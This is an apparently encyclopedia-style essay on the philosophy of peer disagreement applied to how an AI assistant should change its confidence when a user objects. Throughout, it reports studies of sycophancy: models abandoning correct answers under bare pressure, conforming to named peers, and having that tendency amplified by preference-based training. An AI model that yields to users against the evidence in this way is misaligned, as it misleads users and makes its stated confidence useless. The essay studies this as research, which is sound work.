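# Peer disagreement between AI assistants and their users: how much should a user's objection change an assistant's confidence?

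## What is at issue when a user tells an AI assistant it is wrong?

Peer disagreement is disagreement between parties who are about equally likely to be right about the question in dispute. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and rational belief, ask how far, if at all, each party should move toward the other's view when it learns of the disagreement. AI assistants face a version of this problem whenever a user rejects an answer. The user may well know better or may be mistaken, and often the assistant has nothing to go on except the rejection.

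Suppose a user asks an assistant what year a railway bridge opened. The assistant answers 1874 and assigns that answer a probability of 0.8. The user replies, "No, that's wrong," without naming another year or saying how they know. How confident should the assistant now be in 1874?

### Facts, opinions and pressure

A reply like this could contain new information about the bridge, a report of what the user thinks, or social pressure to agree. Much of the difficulty is that real conversations mix the three.

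If the user had mentioned a plaque on the bridge that reads 1876, the assistant would have a new fact to weigh. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes messages like that from "pressure" messages, which assert disagreement without adding information. In one example, a model correctly says that Brendan Canty is a musician, the user doubts it without giving a reason, and the model switches to poet. In another, the model credits a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, the user pastes in a reference note about Max Bruch's concerto, and the model corrects itself.

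A user who says "No, that's wrong" still tells the assistant that they think 1874 is wrong, which is useful evidence if the user is any good at dates. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence, so a model that shifts its probability after hearing one has not necessarily made a mistake.

Pressure is a separate issue. The psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished informational influence, where people follow others because others may know something, from normative influence, where they follow to avoid conflict or win acceptance. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for normative influence. Each model voted on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room, after being given a preference and told that other participants preferred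 the other fruit. Four of the six went along with the others more often when the ballot was named than when it was anonymous. Putting names on a ballot adds no information about which fruit to choose, so information cannot explain the extra conformity.

It is less clear whether the same thing happens on questions with a right answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, told four frontier models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. A user's false claim pulled the models toward the wrong option by about the same amount in both conditions. Much of the yielding on factual questions may therefore come from giving too much weight to a claim in the conversation, rather than from a tendency to please people.

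It is hard to say whether a user's tone should count as evidence. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) used challenges of graded strength, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". The stronger wording might express a more confident opinion, which would make it slightly better evidence, or it might just be ruder. The 14 models in the study validated the user in 85% of replies and kept their original claim in 65%, which shows that a model can validate a user without giving up its claim.

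The subject here is *bare disagreement*, an objection that gives no reason, source or new fact. "No, it was 1876" counts, since it offers no grounds, but naming a year changes how models behave. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) used short factual questions to separate the act of objecting from the answer a user may propose with it. An objection without a proposed answer unsettled correct answers and rarely corrected wrong ones. A proposed answer moved models toward it, whether it was right or wrong. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026), six lines asserting a wrong answer, attributed to nobody, overturned 66.5% of correct answers in six small open models, while a plain request to double-check overturned 10.3%. The user in the bridge example names no year, which avoids the effect of a proposed answer.

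### The terms, applied to the bridge

A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. The assistant's credence that the bridge opened in 1874 is 0.8, and the other 0.2 is spread over all the other years. Even if the user's objection halved the assistant's credence in 1874, that could still be the most likely year, so the assistant can lose confidence in its answer without having reason to replace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) counts any difference in credence as a disagreement and restricts the topic to questions with a fact of the matter. It also separates disagreements about what to believe from disagreements about what to do. An assistant that suspends judgment about the date must still decide what to write back to the user.

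An assistant and a user are *epistemic peers* on a question if they are equally likely to be right about it, for example if each gets 80% of similar questions right. If the assistant gets 80% right, a user who gets 90% right is its *superior*, and one who gets 60% right is its *inferior*. These rankings depend on the question, so a railway historian may be the assistant's superior on bridges and its inferior on tax law.

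*First-order evidence* bears directly on the disputed claim. For the assistant, that includes what its training text contained about the bridge and any web page it has retrieved. *Higher-order evidence* bears on how well one has judged the first-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* retells the standard example, in which a pilot called Aisha works out from her gauges that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is at an altitude where oxygen shortage leaves pilots' calculations right only half the time. The altitude gives her reason to doubt her arithmetic, though it has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. A record showing that the assistant often confuses the year a bridge was finished with the year it opened would likewise be higher-order evidence about 1874.

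The user's objection seems to be both first-order and higher-order evidence, and *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* notes that a single consideration can be both at once. If the user has independent knowledge of the bridge, as they may, the objection is testimony about the date. It is also a sign that the assistant may have misjudged the material it already had. Philosophers' theories of disagreement differ in large part over how to combine these two kinds of evidence.

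*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or yielding to a user more than the evidence warrants. Suppose the objection justifies lowering the assistant's confidence from 0.8 to 0.7. An assistant that drops to 0.2 and apologises for the error is being sycophantic, even if the bridge turns out to have opened in 1876. Shapira and colleagues argue that we should judge an update by the support available at the time, because the assistant could not have used the true answer. To measure sycophancy, Atwell and colleagues present the same opinion once as a third party's and once as the user's, and count as sycophantic any additional change in confidence when the opinion is the user's. This is a good control, but it assumes that the user deserves no more trust than the third party, and a user asking about a bridge in their own town might.

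The way assistants are trained gives a known reason to expect them to defer too much to users' objections. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict their choices, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer those that affirm what the user already thinks, the reward model will give agreement higher scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that light optimisation then increases sycophancy whenever answers that agree with users' false beliefs earn a higher average reward than answers that correct them.

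### What it means for a model to be 80% confident

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three ways researchers arrive at such a number. They can ask the model how confident it is and accept its answer. They can ask it the question about the bridge a hundred times and see whether it answers 1874 about eighty times. Or they can look at the probabilities the model uses to choose each token, a word or piece of a word, as it generates text. Given the statement that the bridge opened in 1874 and the choice of "True" or "False", a model might assign "True" a probability of 0.8.

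These measures can differ, and the token-based one depends heavily on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed across five open models and four sets of questions and changed only the text before it. The average token probability of the same answers was 0.149 after little more than the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The measures can also move in opposite directions during a conversation. In one 7-billion-parameter model that Tran studied, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even where accuracy was flat or rising, while the likelihood of the answer's wording often rose on the same turns.

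There is decent evidence that a probability stated by a capable model, such as 0.8, is worth reasoning about. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model 16 differently worded prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas, one of which was screening for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single hidden number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict the responses. In the strongest models it predicted them well, and the model's answer to one plain request for a probability captured over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models did much worse. The tests involved no objecting user, so they don't show how coherent the probabilities stay under challenge. Smolin and Wilder also found, in two models, that about half of the variation in stated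 probabilities for a given case depended on the reasoning the model had already written out. The same model might therefore say 0.8 in one conversation and 0.7 in another.

"Credence" here means the probability a model states, or one that can be read from its outputs. When the two differ, the stated probability matters more to the user because, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, the user sees only the generated text.

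None of this requires models to have beliefs in the human sense. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive, and add that current methods might fail to measure credences even if they exist. Atwell and colleagues treat the probabilities they elicit as behavioural commitments and make no claim about inner states. Behavioural commitments are enough here, because the user needs answers given at 0.8 to be right about eight times in ten (*calibration*) and those probabilities to change sensibly when evidence arrives.

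### False reversals and missed corrections

An assistant facing a bare objection can go wrong in two ways. It can give up a correct answer after a mistaken objection (a *false reversal*) or keep a wrong answer after a valid one (a *missed correction*). Alnasser and colleagues illustrate false reversal with a model that names London as the capital of the UK, is told that this is completely false, then apologises and offers Edinburgh. Both terms describe outcomes, so neither means exactly the same thing as sycophancy. Even an assistant that gives every objection the weight it deserves will sometimes abandon a correct answer.

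Most studies of sycophancy have counted only the false reversals. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted both. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and after every answer, right or wrong, came the same challenge: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Write *a* for the share of questions a model first gets right, *k* for the share of right answers it then abandons, and *c* for the share of wrong answers it then corrects. The challenge changes accuracy by

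(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*,

which is positive exactly when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). One model, Qwen3-4B, began at 66.0%. With room for a long reply it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. Per thousand questions that comes to about 90 answers lost and 147 gained, a net rise of 5.7 percentage points.

An assistant that never yields has *k* and *c* both at zero, so it makes no false reversals but also keeps all its errors. Lee produced something close to this by altering the same model's internal activity while it answered without reasoning first. Abandoned right answers fell from 6.1% to zero, corrections fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change. The stubbornness can also extend to cases where the user has evidence. Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to hold its correct answers under pressure. On one set of fact-checking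 questions, it yielded 32.9 points less often, but its rate of correcting a wrong answer when shown good evidence fell by about 50 points. (The pressure in that test named a wrong answer, so it was not quite bare.) Among frontier models, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of those suggestions were correct, so Opus 5's resistance also led it to reject some good advice.

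Always yielding is clearly worse. Suppose an assistant gives a hundred answers like the one about the bridge, each with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.8, and a user objects to all of them. The assistant would abandon 80 correct answers along with 20 wrong ones. Even if it then found the right year in all 20 cases, its accuracy would fall from 80% to 20%, and an objection alone doesn't indicate which year to try next. Its stated confidence would also be useless, because the assistant would drop an answer held at 0.99 as readily as one held at 0.8.

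That sum assumes that users object to right and wrong answers equally often. In Lee's experiment they did, by design, so an objection carried no information about whether a particular answer was wrong, and the gains came from the model reconsidering its answers. Real users presumably object more often when the answer is wrong. The assistant should always yield to a user who objects only to wrong answers and give no weight to the objections of one who objects at random. How far it should move from 0.8 depends on where this user falls between those extremes.

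## How far should equally reliable parties move toward each other?

Suppose the user who rejects 1874 is the assistant's epistemic peer. According to the *equal weight view*, the assistant should give the user's opinion as much weight as its own, and end up no more confident that it is right than that the user is right. This is the strongest form of *conciliationism*, the view that someone who learns that a peer disagrees should move their credence toward the peer's. Philosophers developed it by thinking about people, often using questions that a calculator or a second look could settle.

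### The restaurant bill and the two thermometers

The best-known case comes from the philosopher David Christensen. He and a friend are splitting a restaurant bill evenly, with a 20% tip. After doing the sum in their heads, Christensen is confident that each share is $43, and his friend is confident that it is $45. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen adds that they have done this many times, and that when they disagreed, a calculator showed each of them right equally often. Neither has any particular reason to be sharper or slower than usual tonight. Christensen thinks he should become much less confident in $43, and should not remain significantly more confident in it than in $45. Even opponents of conciliationism typically agree with him about this case.

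The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the equal weight view into three claims, and the restaurant case supports all of them. *Defeat* is the claim that a peer's disagreement gives you a reason to believe you are mistaken, and Christensen seems to gain such a reason when he hears "$45". *Equal Weight* is the claim that this reason is as strong as the reason your own opinion gives you to think you are right, so the two figures should be about equally credible. *Independence* is the claim that reasons for discounting a peer's opinion must not depend on the disagreement itself. Christensen could discount his friend's figure because she had drunk too much, but not because the share is $43.

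In another example, two people in the same room have thermometers they know to be equally reliable. One reads 72 and the other 75. It would be irrational for the person whose thermometer reads 72 to keep believing 72 because that thermometer is theirs, or to decide that the other is faulty because it reads 75. The case supports the same three claims, and it supports Equal Weight especially well because owning a thermometer clearly doesn't make it more accurate. It is a weaker guide to disagreements between people's own judgments, because people can inspect the reasons behind their answers.

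In both cases the parties should average their confidence in each answer, not the answers themselves. If one peer has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and the other has 0.3, each moves to 0.5. They should not conclude that the share is $44, because neither calculation supports that figure. Likewise, if the user had said that the bridge opened in 1876, the assistant should not reply with 1875 as a compromise.

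Equal confidence in two answers can mean less than 0.5 in each, since both may be wrong. The encyclopedia describes two students, Janice and Danny, who often get different answers to homework problems. When their answers have differed, Janice has been right 40% of the time, Danny 40%, and neither 20%. The next time they differ, Danny should give each answer 0.4.

Peers should not always average their credences. In *Disagreement as Evidence*, Christensen imagines a doctor who is 0.97 confident in a dosage after allowing for her own fallibility. An equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 0.96 confident in the same dosage. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 0.965, but her colleague's independent agreement should raise it.

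### Elga's test

Adam Elga, the philosopher who named the equal weight view, has a version that doesn't require averaging. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) argues that when you disagree with someone, your probability of being right should be the one you assigned, before working through the question, to being right if the two of you disagreed. He defines a peer as someone for whom that probability is one half. The same rule covers superiors and inferiors, with a different probability.

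You should also take into account what you know about the circumstances of the disagreement. Suppose your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you expected her to be the mistaken one in 80% of disagreements that arose in the heat. If the day is hot, you should be 80% confident that she is mistaken. Elga also lets you consider how much coffee each of you has drunk, how confident each of you felt, and, if you know that your friend tends to forget to carry 1s, whether the sum involves carrying many of them. The circumstances can't include your detailed reasoning about the disputed question, because then applying the test would mean working through that question again.

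"Before" here means with your reasoning about the question set aside. You may have settled the question years before you met your friend, but you can still ask whom you would expect to be right without relying on that reasoning.

Elga defends giving both opinions equal weight mainly by considering what would happen if you gave your own extra weight. You and a friend watch a long series of horse races, and at the start you think you are equally good at judging which horse won. Nobody tells you the results. Suppose that whenever you disagree, you are entitled to be 70% confident that you are right. After a hundred disagreements, you should expect to have been right in about 70 of them, and should be almost certain that you are the better judge. But you have only compared your opinions with hers, and that gives you no evidence that she made most of the mistakes.

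David Enoch accepts this consequence. He thinks that if we could never trust our own abilities beyond what their track record supports, we would soon be sceptics about everything. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, replies that you can trust abilities you know to be fallible and still take seriously evidence that they have just failed. This seems to me to answer the worry about scepticism, but something else might still justify giving your own judgement extra weight.

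### What Independence rules out

Without Independence, Christensen could reason that the share is $43, that his friend got $45, and that she has therefore made a mistake he can ignore. Anyone could dismiss any disagreement this way, even a novice facing many experts. Independence also rules out arguing that she can't be a peer because she got this one wrong. Christensen could still point out that she is tired, that he double-checked and she didn't, or that she has made this kind of mistake before.

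The principle also applies to evidence of error that doesn't come from another person. In *Conciliation without Command*, Chaturvedi and Kashyap describe a logician who is 0.9 confident in a conclusion and then learns that she has taken a drug under which she is right only half the time. She can't argue that the drug must have spared her because her conclusion is correct. She should drop to 0.5, just as she should if an equally good logician were 0.1 confident in the same conclusion. Chaturvedi and Kashyap argue that the reason to conciliate is evidence of one's own fallibility, not an obligation to the other person. If so, an assistant that lowers its confidence out of respect for the user does so for the wrong reason.

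### The bridge

If the user is the assistant's peer on whether the bridge opened in 1874, the assistant cannot use its own answer as evidence that the user is mistaken. It could discount the objection for a separate reason, such as the user having mixed up two bridges earlier in the conversation. Without such a reason, Elga's test gives a probability of one half that the assistant is right, so its credence should fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

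It may seem odd that the original 0.8 offers so little protection. Justin explains why with an example adapted from the philosopher Brandon Carey.

Two copy-editors count the mistakes in the same texts. They agree and are both right 80% of the time, agree and are both wrong 10% of the time, and disagree in the remaining 10%, where each is right half the time. Before comparing counts, each can expect to be right 85% of the time. Once they find that they disagree, that chance falls to 50%. Much of the assistant's initial confidence likewise came from questions on which a peer would have agreed with it.

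The other 0.5 does not go to any particular year. Chaturvedi and Kashyap imagine a multiple-choice problem with the options 23, 25, 28 and 29, where you choose 28 and your peer chooses 25. Your peer's choice gives you a reason to doubt 28 and also a reason to prefer 25 to 23 and 29. If your peer said only "not 28", you would have a reason to doubt 28 but no reason to prefer 25. The user's "No" likewise gives the assistant a reason to doubt its answer but no reason to prefer another year.

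The figure is lower if the two are peers at naming the year, rather than at judging whether 1874 is right. On Janice and Danny's record, Janice would be correct in 60% of their disagreements if she said only "that's wrong", because her objection is correct even when both their answers are wrong. An assistant with Danny's record against the user should lower its confidence to 0.4.

### Absurd disagreements

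Critics object that the view makes us yield even to absurd claims. Suppose you and a friend split the bill for a modest dinner, and you get $28 while she gets $280. You should obviously favour your own answer. Elga agrees, and argues that his test gives this result because her answer strikes you as insane, and you would have said beforehand that you were much more likely to be right in such cases. But if she finds your answer equally insane, and each of you has had to back down in about half of such disputes, you should consider both answers equally likely to be right.

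Christensen considers a harder case, in which he works out $43 on paper, checks it several ways with a calculator, and gets the same answer every time. His friend appears to do the same and announces $45. Many people think he should hardly lower his confidence, even though his only reason for distrusting her seems to be his own calculation. Christensen replies that he has another reason, which is that two people who check a simple sum this carefully almost never get different answers, so one of them is probably joking, lying or badly impaired. He can rule out most of these possibilities more easily for himself than for her. He could have given this argument before seeing the bill, so it doesn't depend on $43 being correct.

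The same argument would let an assistant stand by its claim that London is the capital of the UK, provided it has better information about its own state than about the user's. That condition plausibly holds for joking, but less so for malfunctions the assistant cannot detect. The argument also helps little in the bridge case, because misremembering a date is common enough to explain the disagreement.

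Justin tries a different defence, narrowing Independence. In his example, an editor called Max denies that the Black Death happened. His colleague Rory, who normally counts him as a peer on common historical knowledge, has just read a magazine article about it. Justin thinks Rory may appeal to the article but not to what everyone learns at school, because that is where she and Max are peers. On this reading, an assistant that is the user's peer at recalling dates could still rely on an archive page it had looked up. Justin admits that the proposal faces a problem if Max has read the article too. Kelly and Lackey use similar cases to argue for rejecting Independence altogether.

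### Does the view lead to scepticism?

Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree with us on most controversial questions in politics, philosophy and religion. If they are our peers, the equal weight view seems to require us to suspend judgment on nearly all of these questions, a consequence Elga calls "spinelessness".

Elga replies that we have fewer peers than we think. Ann and Beth disagree not only about abortion but also about whether humans have souls and whether rights matter in ethics. Since Ann thinks Beth is wrong about these related questions, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion, even when she sets aside her own reasoning about it. One might answer that Ann should set aside all these questions, but Elga thinks this would remove so much of her outlook that there would be no fact about how reliable she takes Beth to be. Christensen is less sure, because Ann may still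 be able to assess Beth's honesty, intelligence and familiarity with the arguments if she thinks those are what lead people to the truth.

The date of a bridge is not part of such a cluster, so an assistant can't use Elga's reply there. Suspending judgment about the date would also matter much less, since the assistant could keep its other views.

A related problem matters more for assistants. Christensen imagines someone who challenges nearly all his beliefs, including the belief that he is a reliable thinker. If he sets all those beliefs aside, he has nothing left with which to assess the challenger. A rule that he must conciliate unless he has independent reason to think the other person is wrong would therefore make him a sceptic. He suggests instead that we need to conciliate only as far as we have strong independent reason to think the other person is likely to be right. The two rules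 agree in the restaurant case, where there is a track record. But when an assistant knows nothing about the user, the first rule requires it to yield, while the second allows it to stand firm.

### Does the view undermine itself?

When Christensen wrote *Disagreement as Evidence*, his impression was that philosophers were split roughly evenly over conciliationism. A conciliationist who regards the opponents as peers should therefore not be confident in conciliationism. Christensen accepts that this applies to people drawn to the view, including himself.

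Elga came to think that the problem was worse than a loss of confidence. As Gausselin explains in *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem*, Elga compares conciliationism to a consumer magazine that recommends buying only toaster X, but also recommends following only the advice of a rival magazine, which recommends buying only toaster Y. Nobody can follow all of this advice. Conciliationism gives similarly inconsistent advice when disagreement leads its supporters to adopt a rival view. Elga's solution was to exempt disagreements about disagreement. He argued that any basic method must be dogmatic about its own correctness to give consistent advice.

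Christensen points out that much weaker principles can also defeat themselves. If you think casually about something for ten minutes, then learn that many smarter and better-informed people have studied it at length and independently reached the opposite conclusion, you should surely become less confident. But such people could all reject this principle, and following it would then mean becoming less confident in it. If the mere possibility of self-defeat refuted a principle, we would have to give up this one too.

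In 2024 the philosopher Jonathan Dixon argued that there was "no hope" for conciliationism because peers will also dispute the premises of any defence of it.

Justin replies that Dixon treats belief as all or nothing. With degrees of confidence, a weighted average can stay high if most peers are fairly confident in the view and a few strongly reject it. So self-defeat is avoidable, but if opinion were split as evenly as Christensen thought, the average would be nearer to one half.

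An assistant could avoid the problem by using the equal weight view only for questions like the date of a bridge, because the view would then not apply to disputes about itself. Gausselin raises a problem that is harder to avoid. Suppose Tom is 0.9 confident that Jimmy is his peer, but Jimmy is only 0.1 confident of this. If Tom splits the difference, his confidence falls to 0.5 and he no longer believes that Jimmy is his peer. Suppose also that Tom had already given up a philosophical opinion because Jimmy disagreed with it. Treating Jimmy as a peer gives Tom a reason not to return to that opinion, but deferring to Jimmy about whether they are peers gives him a reason to take it back. Exempting disputes about conciliationism does not solve this problem, because whether Jimmy is a peer is an ordinary empirical question on which Tom should be open to evidence.

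Users create a mild version of this when they write something like "No, that's wrong, though I don't know much about bridges." Under Elga's test, the assistant could treat the disclaimer as one more circumstance and ask how often people who object in those words turn out to be right. That gives the assistant a usable number, although it may not satisfy Gausselin, in whose puzzle Tom's evidence still supports counting Jimmy as a peer.

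Justin's broader defence separates conciliationism's claim about peers from a more general assumption behind it, which he calls First-Order Import. It holds that evidence of your unreliability about a claim should change how confident you are in the claim itself. Justin argues that several of the best-known objections, including self-defeat, are really aimed at this assumption, which also underlies the usual verdict about the pilot short of oxygen. He does not try to prove the assumption, but thinks conciliationism probably follows if it is true. A philosopher who rejects it could grant that the user is as reliable as the assistant and still hold that the assistant should stay at 0.8.

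## When may a party to a disagreement keep its view?

According to the *steadfast view*, a party may rationally keep its credence when a peer disagrees. An assistant could stay 0.8 confident in 1874 after a user objects, even if it accepts that the user is right about such things as often as it is. To defend this view, philosophers have to reject part of the equal weight view. Some reject Defeat and say that a peer's disagreement need not be a reason to think you are mistaken. Others accept that it is a reason, but either say it is weaker than the one your own opinion provides or reject Independence and let you use the disputed reasoning against your peer.

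### Evidence the other party lacks

Peter van Inwagen worries that philosophers would have to give up nearly all their views if they could not hold them against equally qualified opponents. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) quotes his claim that any philosopher who isn't a sceptic must think it possible to hold a view against such opponents. Van Inwagen explains this by suggesting that you may have an insight you can't put into words. If your peer lacks it, her contrary opinion doesn't show that you have misjudged anything.

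Your peer may have private evidence too, so yours helps you keep your view only if you have reason to think it is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case from Richard Feldman in which two people with equally good eyesight look out of a window. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle of the quad, and the other seems to see nobody there. Neither can share their visual experience with the other, yet both should become much less confident.

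An assistant has a lot of private evidence about the bridge, because it learned from text that the user has never read and that the assistant cannot list. But the user may have private evidence too, from walking past the bridge every morning. If the two are peers, the assistant has no reason to think its own private evidence is better.

In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly (2006) starts from the opposite situation, in which both parties have the same evidence. One of his examples is whether Harry Truman used the atomic bomb against Japan partly to frighten the Soviet Union, a question on which two historians could disagree after studying the same documents. Kelly separates the claim about Truman from the claim that the documents support it. A competent colleague's opinion is evidence about what the documents support. If you also treat it as evidence about Truman, you seem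 to count the documents twice, once directly and once through your colleague's reaction to them.

He compares this to car insurance. Insurers charge teenagers more because teenagers drive more recklessly on average. An insurer that knew exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drives would not need to consider her age. Statisticians say the facts about her driving "screen off" her age. Having the documents might screen off a colleague's opinion of them in the same way.

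Kelly didn't consider this argument decisive, and there is a good reply to it. When a forensic expert concludes that the evidence points to the defendant, the conclusion seems to strengthen the case even for a jury that has seen the same evidence, because the jury may have misread it. The insurer in Kelly's example doesn't face this risk, because Kelly stipulates that it knows how the teenager drives.

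Even if the argument works, it doesn't help with the bridge, because it applies only when you already have the evidence your peer is relying on. A user who says "No, that's wrong" may be relying on evidence the assistant doesn't have. Kelly himself says that we should give considerable weight to opinions that rest on evidence we lack. The argument fits better when a user has pasted in a contract and disagrees with the assistant about what a clause means.

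A disagreement might also fail to defeat a view because the same evidence permits more than one reasonable credence. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines two people who share their evidence, one with a credence of 0.7 and the other with a slightly lower one. Each already recognised that the other's credence would be reasonable too. It is hard to see why either should change credence when they meet. A defender of equal weight can resist this by insisting on the *uniqueness thesis*, that a body of evidence supports exactly one credence in a claim.

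Christensen thinks this tolerance is hard to maintain when something depends on the answer. In his example, two doctors have examined the same patient and read the same literature, but one is 65% confident in theory A and the other is 65% confident in theory B. Theory A calls for an excruciating treatment. The first doctor can hardly admit that her colleague's opinion is just as well supported and then order the treatment because her own opinion happens to be different. Kelly's example also covers only a small difference in confidence between two people who both find the claim fairly likely. A user who says that 1874 is wrong disagrees by much more.

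### Trusting one's own judgement

Richard Foley, Ralph Wedgwood and David Enoch defend giving your own opinion extra weight. Foley argues that you are entitled to rely on your own faculties, even when the other person is challenging them, because you can't deal with a disagreement any other way. He adds that when you know nothing about the other person's record or training, the conflict itself undermines their credibility, because "by my lights, the person has become unreliable". Wedgwood holds that it is rational to have a basic trust in your own mental states that you can't have in anyone else's. Croce's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* traces these arguments to the difference between seeing a dispute from inside and from outside.

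Critics reply that you also rely on your own faculties to judge that the other person is your peer and disagrees with you. If you trust your faculties about the restaurant bill, you should trust them about this too, which gives you a reason to revise your view. A novice also has a first-person perspective, so the argument seems to let them ignore an expert, which they aren't entitled to do.

Self-trust looks like an even weaker reason to keep a view when the party is an AI assistant. People have to rely on their own judgement partly because nobody has tested it on most of the questions they face. An assistant's developers can ask it thousands of questions with known answers and count its mistakes, and users can run smaller tests. If the developers find that the assistant is right 80% of the time when it gives a date with 0.8 confidence, that record justifies the 0.8 without any appeal to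 self-trust. If it is right only 60% of the time, self-trust can't justify staying at 0.8.

Developers, who are outside the dispute, also influence how the assistant responds to objections. To them, the assistant and the user are two sources with error rates, like the two thermometers. They may have good reason to favour the more reliable source, but they have no reason to favour an answer just because it is the assistant's own.

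Measurement doesn't entirely remove the assistant's need to trust itself. The assistant still has to judge which kind of question it is facing, and the developers' test questions may differ from those users ask. But it needs the same judgement to interpret the user's objection, so trusting that judgement doesn't favour its own view over the user's.

### Judging the evidence correctly

The *right reasons view* says that you may keep your view if you responded correctly to the evidence. Kelly defended a version of it in his earlier essay. Suppose you and I have the same evidence, which supports some claim. You believe the claim, while I misjudge the evidence and reject it. Once we share our opinions, our evidence includes them too. If the two opinions have equal weight, they seem to cancel out, leaving only the original evidence. You should therefore keep your belief, and I should change mine.

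Unlike self-trust, this doesn't permit both of us to keep our views. It also doesn't require you to think that you are the better judge in general. Kelly compares us to two equally good chess players, one of whom may still win a particular game decisively.

Michael Titelbaum reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a false belief about what rationality requires is always a rational mistake. If so, misleading evidence about your own reasoning can't make it rational to abandon a correct response. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Disagreement* gives the example of a detective who stays up all night studying a crime and concludes that Lefty probably did it. Her lieutenant then tells her that her reasoning after sleepless nights has always been atrocious, although it seemed fine to her at the time. Many epistemologists think she should become much less confident, but Titelbaum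 and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio think she needn't if she assessed the evidence correctly.

Kelly later gave up the view. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture, correctly recognises that the proof works and becomes practically certain of the result. She shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time, and each independently declares it unsound. Once the whole profession has rejected it, she can't reasonably remain certain, even though the proof is sound. So the first colleague's opinion must have counted for something. If she could ignore it completely, she would be just as certain when she asked the second colleague, and could ignore that opinion for the same reason.

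He also came to think the cancelling argument was mistaken. Two opposed opinions of equal strength still move the reasonable credence some way towards 0.5, because a larger share of the total evidence now favours neither side.

The right reasons view has a more practical problem for an assistant. If developers tell an assistant to keep any answer that its evidence supports, one that answers 1874 will judge that its evidence supports 1874 and keep that answer, whether or not it is right. Kelly accepts that bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning from the inside. He may be correct to deny that the two therefore have the same standing, but that distinction only helps us grade the assistant afterwards.

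Developers who know when the bridge opened could use the standard in training by rewarding the assistant for keeping right answers and abandoning wrong ones. To do well, the assistant would have to learn to recognize signs that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Some such signs exist, since an assistant whose answers at 0.99 confidence are right more often than its answers at 0.8 has some ability to tell which answers are more likely to be right. But the assistant would then be relying on how often those signs accompany a right answer, rather than keeping its view simply because it had reasoned correctly.

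### Two plus two

Jennifer Lackey agrees with the equal weight view about the restaurant bill but not about every dispute. In her case *Elementary Math*, she and Harry, a colleague of six years, are working out who else from their department will be at a conference. Two people are going on Wednesday and two on Thursday, and she says that since 2 + 2 = 4, four others will be there. Harry replies, "But 2+2 does not equal 4." Lackey finds it implausible that she should become less confident in the sum, let alone suspend judgment about it.

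*A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance* (Lackey, 2008) explains the difference by how much justified confidence you have in the disputed belief and what you know about yourself. If your confidence was very high and well justified before the disagreement, you may count the disagreement as evidence that the other person isn't your peer. This conflicts with Independence. If your confidence was lower, as with the bill, you should revise it substantially.

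Lackey should suspect Harry rather than herself because she has *personal information*: she knows more about her own alertness and sincerity than about Harry's. Someone who disputes 2 + 2 = 4 must be malfunctioning badly or not speaking seriously, and she can rule out both possibilities more easily for herself. Her high confidence alone wouldn't explain why she should suspect him, since he may be just as confident.

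Christensen's *Lucky Lotto* case suggests that high justified confidence isn't what entitles a party to keep its view. Your friend has one ticket in a million-ticket lottery. Each ticket carries three numbers, and their sum is the number entered in the draw. You are almost certain that the ticket lost even before you add up its numbers, and your total doesn't match the winning number. Then your friend, who has also been adding them, exclaims, "I won!" You had excellent justification for thinking the ticket had lost, but you shouldn't conclude that your friend is worse at adding.

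Some invented error rates show why. Suppose each of you gets such a sum wrong once in a hundred times, and a wrong sum has a one-in-a-million chance of matching the winning number. One explanation is that the ticket won, which had a one-in-a-million chance, and you made a mistake, which had a one-in-a-hundred chance. The other is that the ticket lost, your friend made a mistake, which also had a one-in-a-hundred chance, and the wrong total happened to match, which had a one-in-a-million chance. If your friend is sincere, the two explanations are about equally likely, so your confidence that the ticket lost should fall from above 0.999999 to about one half.

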